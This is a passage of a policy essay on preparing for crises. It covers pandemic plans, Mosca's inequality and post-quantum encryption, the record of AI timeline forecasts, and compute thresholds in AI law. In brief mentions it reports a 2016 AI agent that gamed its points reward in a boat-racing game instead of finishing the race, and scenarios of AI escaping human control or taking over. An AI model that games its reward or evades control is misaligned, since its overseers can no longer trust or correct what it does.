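Christopher Wormald, the health department's most senior civil servant, said the department had been "overreliant on plans" and now thought more about flexible capabilities that it could combine to suit whatever disease appeared. Patrick Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser, also favoured general capabilities over a specific response for every eventuality. A laboratory that can test for one virus can usually adapt to test for another. But laboratories and trained staff cost money every year, while a written plan costs almost nothing to keep. Catherine Little, a senior Treasury official, argued that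 the Treasury didn't have the resources to write a detailed plan for every contingency. Hallett accepted that a rigid plan would have been of little use, but thought the Treasury could at least have listed the main economic options.

### Encryption and Mosca's inequality

In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the most common kinds of encryption. These depend on problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any reasonable time, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. Nobody knows when someone will build a quantum computer that large, but cryptographers have been preparing for it ever since Shor's result. Their work, called post-quantum cryptography, is to replace today's methods with ones that should withstand such a machine.

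Waiting until a code-breaking machine is close before switching to new encryption can be a mistake. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, devised a simple test that shows why. Let X be the number of years that data must stay secret, Y the number of years the switch will take, and Z the number of years until the machine exists. If X + Y > Z, it is already too late to protect all the data.

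Suppose a hospital has to keep its records secret for 20 years and needs 8 years to replace its encryption, and the machine is 15 years away. Then X + Y is 28, which is 13 more than Z. An attacker can copy encrypted records now and store them until the machine is ready. A record sent today should stay secret until year 20, but the attacker could read it in year 15, 5 years too early. A record sent in year 8, on the last day of the old system, should stay secret until year 28, so it would be exposed for 13 years. Even if the hospital could replace its encryption overnight, that would not protect records the attacker had already copied.

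The hospital's appointment reminders are sensitive for perhaps a year. For these, X + Y is 9, which leaves the hospital six years to spare, so it should start with the patient records.

Mosca's test doesn't require a precise forecast. The hospital gets the same answer for its records whether the machine is 5 or 25 years away, because anything under 28 years means the hospital is late. It only has to believe that the machine will probably arrive within 28 years, and planners who can't agree on a date may still agree on that.

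The inequality only partly applies to AI laws. A law that requires companies to test new models has no old secrets to protect, so X is zero, and the law only has to be working before a dangerous model exists. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures, for example, would take effect 18 months after it passed, too late for anything that arrived sooner. But X matters again when a company does something it can't take back, such as publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. People will still have copies years later when someone finds a way to misuse them.

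### Finding replacements that work

Switching early is useful only if the new encryption is sound. In 2016 the US standards agency, NIST, invited cryptographers around the world to propose replacements. It received 82 proposals by the deadline in November 2017 and accepted 69 as complete. NIST then published these so that anyone could try to break them. It cut the list to 26 in 2019 and to 15 in 2020.

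Some proposals failed very late. Rainbow was one of three finalists among methods for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. In February 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens published an attack on it, *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*. That July, NIST advanced another method, SIKE, to a further round. Within a month the researchers Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru had broken its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Neither attack needed a quantum computer, and the one on SIKE used a theorem from 1997 that experts on the method could in principle have applied at any time.

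A government that rushed to adopt SIKE in 2017 would have replaced encryption that a future quantum computer might break with encryption that an ordinary computer could already break. NIST avoided this by taking eight years. But organisations could hardly begin to switch before they knew what to switch to, so Mosca's Y has to include the wait.

NIST published its first three post-quantum cryptography standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The third, SLH-DSA, also produces signatures but uses different mathematics. It is slower and its signatures are much larger, so it is mainly a backup in case someone finds a way to break lattice-based signatures. In March 2025 NIST chose HQC, which doesn't use lattices either, as a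 backup for ML-KEM, and planned to finish that standard in 2027.

The switch is uneven. Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of web traffic, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic it handled used post-quantum key agreement. Browser makers could add this with a software update, and they chose to combine the old and new methods so that an attacker has to break both. Equipment such as satellites and factory controllers is much harder to update and can stay in service for decades. A 2022 White House memorandum set a goal of removing as much of the risk as feasible by 2035.

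### The test of late 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results that one of its internal Claude models had found. Three supported the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The fourth described a new attack in which a quantum computer could solve certain problems about structured lattices in "quasi-polynomial" time. As the problem gets bigger, the work grows far more slowly than the exponential rate that makes encryption safe. The proofs had passed the checking program Lean, which left little need to argue about whether they were right, but people still had to work out what they meant for encryption in use.

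ML-KEM and ML-DSA also use structured lattices, so the attack could have threatened them too. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which a panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group released almost immediately, found that the attack did not break either standard. The panel expected the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to continue the switch. On 3 December, NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

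In the same week, US officials urged organisations to switch to the replacements faster because of unpublished discoveries about the cryptography now in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's papers, which had given people a new reason to worry about the replacements, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

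In Mosca's terms, the unpublished discoveries may have made Z smaller, though nobody outside a small circle can tell by how much. If the hospital now has to plan for 5 years instead of 15, its patient records go from 13 years late to 23 years late, and its appointment reminders go from having 6 years to spare to being 4 years late. The hospital's priorities stay the same, but it can no longer leave the easy part until last.

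The preparations held up well that week, and better than the UK's influenza strategy did in 2020. Cryptographers had spent years publicly trying to break the candidate algorithms, whereas nobody had seriously challenged the influenza plan's assumptions. NIST had also prepared backups that it hoped never to use. But the backup for ML-KEM was not due until 2027, so if the attack had worked on ML-KEM, organisations would have had no finished NIST standard to move to for key agreement.

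A few days of good news don't prove that the lattice standards will last, especially if AI systems keep finding new mathematics. Cryptographers also have an advantage over people preparing for AI crises. Shor's result showed exactly which systems would fail and why, more than 20 years before NIST asked for replacements, whereas experts still disagree about what an AI crisis would be.

### Preparing for an AI crisis

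The US government has made some preparations. In June 2024 its cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran an exercise with more than 50 experts from government and industry on how they would respond to an attack involving AI. CISA published a guide to sharing information about such incidents in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government asked agencies to include AI in their incident response plans. This work is mostly about cybersecurity, where agencies already have procedures they can extend.

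*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines how well the US government could detect and respond to a wider range of events: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a powerful model, and someone using a public model to develop biological weapons. Planners who use several scenarios are less likely to repeat the British mistake of preparing for only one kind of event, but the real crisis may still not resemble any of them.

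Plenty of legal text is also available. The three bills of December 2026 would let the government block dangerous models, and think tanks have written drafts too. If a crisis came during the next Congress, legislators could take sections from any of these, much as they drew on existing proposals for health care in 2009.

In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm thinks that such proposals lack a strategy for getting heard. Years before a crisis, advocates would start getting to know the congressional staff who draft bills, so that those staff call them first in an emergency. Proposals should be short enough to anchor a negotiation and should circulate widely in advance. Advocates should also spread a clear description of the problem, because in the confusion after a disaster people will accept whatever explanation they hear first. The essay cites a March 2026 Chatham House report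 that also recommends having policies in position before a crisis.

Companies have a head start in this. gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists, and notes that several bodies that used to bring outside experts into government have closed or become inactive. One was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks until the government dissolved it in the middle of an inquiry. Its loss matters because official investigators are among the few people who can describe the causes of a disaster and expect both parties to listen.

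The evidence for the argument is thinner. gabsherm presents it as a hypothesis, and the essay is the first of a planned series. It gives three examples of crisis laws that followed existing proposals: the PATRIOT Act, the 2008 bank rescue, and a 2022 law that makes operators of critical infrastructure report cyberattacks. As gabsherm acknowledges, all three grew out of relationships inside government. They show that it helps to have such relationships already, which an outside group may not be able to gain through better communication.

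The bank rescue is also a weaker example than it looks. gabsherm says its terms came largely from a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before. But the House voted down the first bill, and the Treasury soon spent much of the money on bank shares instead of the bad mortgage assets it had asked to buy. The early draft mattered most for the broad authority that the Treasury requested in it.

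The reporting law is more useful as a guide to timing. An official commission published more than 80 recommendations on cybersecurity nine months before the discovery of the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders got into several US agencies through a software update. Congress passed the law 15 months after that discovery, and CISA then missed an October 2025 deadline for the detailed rules. Even with a written proposal, experts Congress already knew and a crisis, companies still didn't have to report anything under the law nearly five years after the hack was discovered.

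The examples of Kefauver and Warren support the case for communication better. Kefauver's bill was stuck until he gave the press a story about a dangerous drug, and Warren's toaster analogy made an obscure problem easy to explain before most people knew it existed. Neither needed a large budget. But Kefauver was a senator with a subcommittee, and Warren was lucky to have chosen the right problem. An advocate who spends years preparing the public for an AI-designed pathogen may find that the first disaster is a failure of automated trading, and will have to decide quickly whether the old message still applies.

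## How well can the arrival of AI capabilities be forecast?

Mosca's test requires an estimate of Z, the number of years until a machine can break today's encryption, but a rough estimate is enough. People preparing for AI capabilities also need to estimate when those capabilities will arrive, and their estimates are even rougher.

### What a timeline contains

A useful timeline names a capability and gives a median and an interval. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the capability has a 50 percent chance of existing. An 80 percent interval runs from the date by which that chance is 10 percent to the date by which it is 90 percent.

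In March 2026 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave a median forecast of 2038 for the arrival of transformative AI, by which he means AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80 percent interval was 3 to 100 years from then, or roughly 2029 to 2126.

Daniel Kokotajlo is known for expecting powerful AI soon. He is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI takes over developing better AI. In early 2026, his median forecast for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but his 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to after 2050.

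Ord calculated that Kokotajlo's distribution implies a 28 percent chance that such AI arrives in the current US presidential term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that, and 24 percent later. A planner who heard only "2030" would prepare for the next term and, on Kokotajlo's numbers, would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, although he gave only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. The same forecast could fairly be summarized as "2028", "2030" or "probably not before 2029".

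Naming one year can also damage credibility. Most people treat the year as a deadline, and Ord expects some of them to dismiss the whole subject if 2027 passes without the predicted advances. Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved to 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, and the year in the title was meant as an illustration.

### Different forecasts, different events

Forecasts also disagree because they are about different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, distinguishes three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, then comes into wide use, and later measurably affects the economy or national security. A computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and an economist who expects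 no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Electricity had a similar delay, with American manufacturing taking two to four decades to become more productive after factories first adopted it.

Small changes in a question's wording can shift forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, though most readers would probably take these to be nearly the same event.

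The newest forecasts use several definitions. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, predicts when there will be an "Automated Coder", meaning that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group's timelines had shortened slightly again by August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

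The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. It defines AGI as a commercial system that beats the top tenth of professionals on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The panel therefore gave AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050 (80 percent of 50 percent), which makes it somewhat less likely than not, though people tend to shorten the forecast to "2050".

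Some forecasts don't define what they predict. In October 2026 the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on whether that prediction can be scored, points out that the report doesn't explain what would count as AGI. By the report's own scoring, two of its ten predictions from the year before were right, five were partly right and three were wrong.

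In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated this as a testable prediction and gave it about a 6 percent chance of coming true.

### The record on measured abilities

Forecasts about the near future can be checked against results. The largest set of results comes from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, whose 169 participants included experts in the subjects and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the 38 of 172 questions that already had answers. Four of these were about what AI systems could do, and the table shows the probability each group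 had given to the actual result.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same general advance in language models lies behind all four mistakes, so they are not fully independent. The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and the experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air was 60 times too high.

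Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individually, neither did better than a formula that continued the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but still didn't beat the formula. Many of the questions were about rare events or things that change slowly, which gave the formula some advantage.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes another contest, which the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021, where professional forecasters also underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. Forecasters underestimated progress again in a follow-up for 2023, and AI experts were even further off. In a survey in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, machine learning experts thought it would be years before AI could write a high school history essay.

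Later forecasts of test scores were better. A group of 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter, predicted at the end of 2024 what the values of several measures would be a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
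| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

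Half of these forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were more willing than most to predict fast progress. They still badly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking. Some of those who explained their forecasts had thought the hacking benchmark Cybench looked hard and hadn't extrapolated from earlier scores. The error mattered for AI governance because Mythos's hacking ability alarmed Washington four months later.

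Expert forecasts from 2025 and 2026 were soon out of date too. The research group METR measures an AI system's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what the time horizon at 80 percent success would be at the end of the year. The horizon at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Mythos.

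In August and September 2025, the 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) also considered the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of hard questions in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is 4 percent a year. In September 2026, Live Science reported that OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to the problem on the equations of fluid flow. This doesn't make the 60 percent forecast wrong, but few of these experts can have expected a solution within about a year.

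Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and not by much. Someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have forecast well. Todd has a stake in this result, having argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but it agrees with the tournament results.

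A measured trend can sometimes help settle an argument quickly. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the statistician Nate Silver thought AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected 1 to 2. By July 2026 the institute thought AI had probably matched them on its ForecastBench test (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disagrees. Its *Not So Fast* says AI hasn't equalled its forecasters in client work, though it admits the sample is small. Even if Good Judgment is right, Silver's dates look much too late.

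### Forecasts that came too early

The record looks different for predictions about AI's effects on society. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known public predictions and had settled five by September. The prediction of a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal came true. The four that failed were that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site chooses the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most, so its failure rate is weak evidence about predictions in general. But three of the four failures were about work, where employers have to change how they operate before a new capability makes much difference.

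Revenue is an exception, since even enthusiastic forecasters predicted only about half of what the companies were earning. AI companies' revenue can evidently grow very fast without AI replacing a profession.

Errors in forecasting public opinion matter more to anyone waiting for a policy window. The 421 forecasters expected about three times as much public concern about technology as there was. When the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* in August 2026, it found that AI was developing at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed, and that the scenario's largest error was in how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. The group wonders whether it chose a poor survey to measure this. In the scenario, China's government also merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which hasn't happened as far as the group can tell.

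People who follow AI closely seem to underestimate how soon it will gain new capabilities and overestimate how quickly others will react. An advocate who correctly predicts when a dangerous capability will arrive may still be wrong about when the policy window will open if they assume that Congress will respond at once.

### Looking more than ten years ahead

Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because no forecast of its arrival has been settled yet. Sarma and colleagues cite an older analysis of 95 predictions about AI, which found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had failed. Forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the prediction.

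The forecast dates have since moved much closer. The median on the prediction site Metaculus went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though its definition is easier to meet than most. This shift is partly a reason for suspicion, because a good forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict. Anyone who expects to revise in one direction should do so immediately. A 37-year shift in six years suggests that earlier forecasters missed something, but it doesn't show whether the current dates are still too late or now too early.

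Accuracy on short-range questions doesn't help much in choosing whose long-range forecasts to believe. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the questions resolved so far had almost no correlation with people's views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Among the 421 people who made forecasts for 2025, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. The tournament's next batch of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and experts gave it 9 percent.

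The best-known test of long-range forecasting outside AI is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, published in 2023 by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues. It examined predictions from 1988 and 1997, in which specialists and generalists estimated the chances that particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that their borders would change over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also declined faster with time.

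This is some evidence that expertise can still be useful 25 years ahead. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose to ask about things that seldom change, so a forecaster could score well by expecting the world to stay much as it was. A few events could also have changed the specialists' lead, which would have been bigger if Iran had built a bomb by 2022, while a nuclear war would have eliminated it. In AI, by contrast, forecasters have done worst when they assumed that little would change.

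### How wide should the distribution be?

Ord thinks everyone should have a broad distribution over when AI capabilities will arrive. Well-informed people disagree about the timing, and someone with a narrow range has to believe that most of the others are mistaken. Many of these people have broad distributions themselves.

There are decent arguments against going as far as Ord does. Forecasters disagree partly because they define their targets differently, so a planner who combines forecasts of an automated programmer with forecasts of a transformed economy will get a spread wider than anyone's real uncertainty about either. However, Sarma and colleagues find that much disagreement remains even among people who use the same definition and data. A planner could also give less weight to the forecasters who expect the slowest progress, because they have been wrong more often, though the tournament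 results suggest that this track record is weak evidence about distant dates.

The AI Futures Project's more direct argument is that separate methods now give similar answers. One method starts from "uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. It assumes that the extra speed (uplift minus one) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2026 that uplift was 2, that the extra speed doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. On these estimates, the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028.

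Changing the inputs moves the date relatively little. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04 as something like a lower bound for the present. From that starting point, the extra speed must double almost 9 times, which moves the date to spring 2030. If the extra speed doubles every 3.6 months instead of every 5, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, the date is late 2027. These dates span less than three years, compared with nearly a century for Ord's interval.

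The group also extrapolated company revenue and METR's time horizons, and both gave Kokotajlo about the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The methods are less independent than they look, because the same person guessed the inputs to all of them, and the group admits that it may have unconsciously favoured its existing views. Its third forecaster, Brendan, thought the model's forecast was too confident and lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent.

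A fairly narrow range therefore seems reasonable for a well-defined skill that people already measure and that may be only two or three years away. Such a range is much harder to justify for transformative AI, because nobody knows how many other abilities it requires or how long each will take. The group's dates also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down, so they don't account for the effect of any law that people succeed in passing to slow it.

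### What a planner can use

Sarma and colleagues rate the signals by how consistent they are across sources. Growth in computing power, company investment and the general shift towards earlier predicted dates rate highest, while specific dates for AGI and forecasts of economic effects rate lowest. This fits the track record of forecasting, since trends in measured abilities have predicted progress better than most people's judgment, at least for a year or two ahead.

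Waiting for the long-range uncertainty to resolve is risky. Even if METR's trend continued perfectly, nobody knows what task length corresponds to AGI. Companies also keep much of the best evidence private, such as how much AI is speeding up their own research. If that research accelerates sharply, outsiders may find out late. Sarma and colleagues warn that the most important decisions may have to be made before the evidence is available.

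One proposal is to tie plans to observable events, such as AI systems finishing weeks-long software projects without help or automating more than half of AI research. People then don't have to agree on a date. But an event is a useful trigger only if it leaves enough time to act. An agency that needs two years to hire evaluators can't wait for a sign that comes six months before the danger.

For most decisions, the chance that a capability will arrive before a measure can take effect is more useful to a planner than the median arrival date. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in November 2027, most of its measures would start in May 2029. Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution gives at least a 28 percent chance that AI would match top experts before then, and Ord's gives about a 10 percent chance that transformative AI would arrive before then. The two forecasts are of different things and their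 medians are eight years apart, but either probability would justify emergency powers that work from the first day, while still being low enough that the slower measures are worth passing.

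## How quickly does preparatory work on AI go out of date?

A measure can take effect in time and still be out of date because AI has changed since it was written. Preparatory work from the same year can age differently. Some of the numbers lawmakers chose in 2023 already look wrong, while a testing team the British government set up that year is still examining new models.

### Compute thresholds

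A compute threshold applies a rule to any AI model trained with more than a set number of operations (additions and multiplications). President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Winter and Bullock note in *The Governance Misspecification Problem* (2024) that these figures applied only until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition. No publicly known model had used 10^26 operations when the order was issued, so the rule was meant for the next generation.

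President Trump repealed the order after less than 15 months, but SB 1047, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all reused its threshold of 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act set a threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

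By late 2026, some very advanced models fell below the American threshold of 10^26 training operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models released that year were below it, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had usually overestimated how much computation the models took to train.

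According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone can miss capable models, and that it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, outside the rules. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, a claim that also promotes Anthropic.

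Most of a leading company's new models now fall below the 10^26 threshold, but that count probably includes small, cheap models that nobody wanted to regulate, so it is weak evidence that the threshold had a half-life of about three years. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the statement that most new models fall below the threshold is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more computing. SB 53 places its duties on companies, so a large developer with one model over the threshold has to publish a safety framework no matter how little computing its other models used. The serious gap in the law is that it doesn't cover a company that reaches the same abilities without ever crossing the threshold.

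The forum post was about international agreements. Some proposals would let researchers publish better training methods freely, assuming governments could monitor every computing cluster big enough to use them. If a frontier model needs less computing than people thought, more clusters are big enough, and some of them may be unmonitored. The disclosure therefore cast doubt on a central assumption of schemes that people had been preparing for years.

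Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it work longer on each answer, and a training threshold doesn't count that computation. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, therefore thinks rules tied only to the scale of training are likely to be incomplete. The article is a review with no new data, but Kaplan's disclosure makes its conclusion more plausible.

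### What a sixfold yearly gain does to 10^26

Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. To estimate how fast this happens, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first used scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

C = k log F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations used to train it, k is how much capability rises as F grows, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The estimates were 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which gives a factor of about 6.

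On that estimate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year (10^26/6) and about 4.6 × 10^23 in three years (10^26/6^3). The requirement falls tenfold, to 10^25, in about 15 months. Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold tenfold would therefore make up for about that much progress, and then lawmakers would have to lower it again.

The factor of 6 is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and the families disagreed. The full range ran from no yearly gain to a fiftyfold one. An older paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), found a much slower rate. The computing needed to match a well-known 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. The choice of rate greatly affects how long a threshold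 lasts.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What took 10^26 operations takes, after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (image classifiers, 2012 to 2019) | 5.9 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| 4-fold (k from Llama 2) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 20-fold (k from Llama 3.1) | 5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. They also had to assume that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large models, because they lacked the data to check. Any of their computing figures taken from outside estimates may be too high in the way Kaplan described. If recent models used less computing than estimated, efficiency has been improving faster than this method shows.

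The calculation also holds capability fixed, which suits only some laws. If legislators are worried about a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, the threshold has to fall as efficiency improves. If they want to cover only the few most advanced developers each year, it may have to rise, because those developers keep buying more computers. If a law sets a threshold without saying which of these purposes it serves, later officials have to guess.

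### Governance misspecification

Winter and Bullock call this kind of failure "governance misspecification". It happens when a law relies on a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what legislators care about, and the proxy doesn't serve the law's purpose. The term comes from AI safety research. In 2016 OpenAI trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, assuming that a high score would mean a fast race. The system scored more by circling in one spot and repeatedly hitting the same targets, and it never finished the course. A law that uses the number of computing operations as a proxy for safety can fail in much the same way.

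A misspecified law can be underinclusive, missing things it should cover, or overinclusive, covering things it should leave alone. Proxies are often worth using despite these errors. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour penalizes some safe drivers and allows some dangerous ones, but it is much easier to enforce than a rule to "drive safely". With AI, however, a good proxy can quickly become a bad one.

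Winter and Bullock expect a compute threshold to become both underinclusive and overinclusive. Models below the threshold get more dangerous as methods improve, and as computing gets cheaper, more small companies can afford to train ordinary models that exceed it. Winter and Bullock give the example of a simple image classifier that cost $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Their closest precedent is a set of US export controls from the 1990s. To keep powerful computers away from foreign weapons designers, the government required a licence to export a "supercomputer", which it defined in 1991 as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon caught up, so officials raised the limit six times, including three times in 2000, to 85,000 million. On average, the limit doubled every year. By the late 1990s, buyers could also link many cheap,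 uncontrolled computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on a single machine would have worked. The government kept using the same measure until 2006.

Officials at least knew which way to move that limit, whereas someone in charge of an AI threshold may have good reasons to move it either way. Lowering it would cover efficient and dangerous models, and raising it would spare harmless ones, but no single number can do both.

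Definitions in words can fail in the same way, sometimes within months. In 2011 Nevada passed the first US law on driverless cars. Its definition of an autonomous vehicle accidentally covered new cars with automatic collision avoidance, so the legislature had to replace the law. The mistake came more from careless drafting than from new technology, and it was easy to correct because every car buyer in the state would have noticed it. A law that fails to cover a dangerous model may go uncorrected for much longer.

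### Test scores

Legislators could avoid the proxy by basing a law on tests of what models can do, but these tests go out of date quickly too. Ho and colleagues note that most tests saturate within years or even months of their introduction, meaning that the best models' scores become too high to distinguish between them.

Success rates on the hacking test Cybench rose from 5 to 96 percent in about two years, not counting Mythos, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), an article by the Brussels think tank CEPS.

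Ho and colleagues use a formula that helps to explain why tests wear out so suddenly. A model's score is

σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, α is how sharply scores respond to capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models improve by about 0.55 units of capability a year. Suppose α is 5. A year of progress that starts a little below the test's difficulty then raises the score from 20 to 80 percent. The same amount of progress, starting from 92 percent, raises it only to 99.4. AI has improved just as much in both years, but an official who watches the score would think it had almost stopped.

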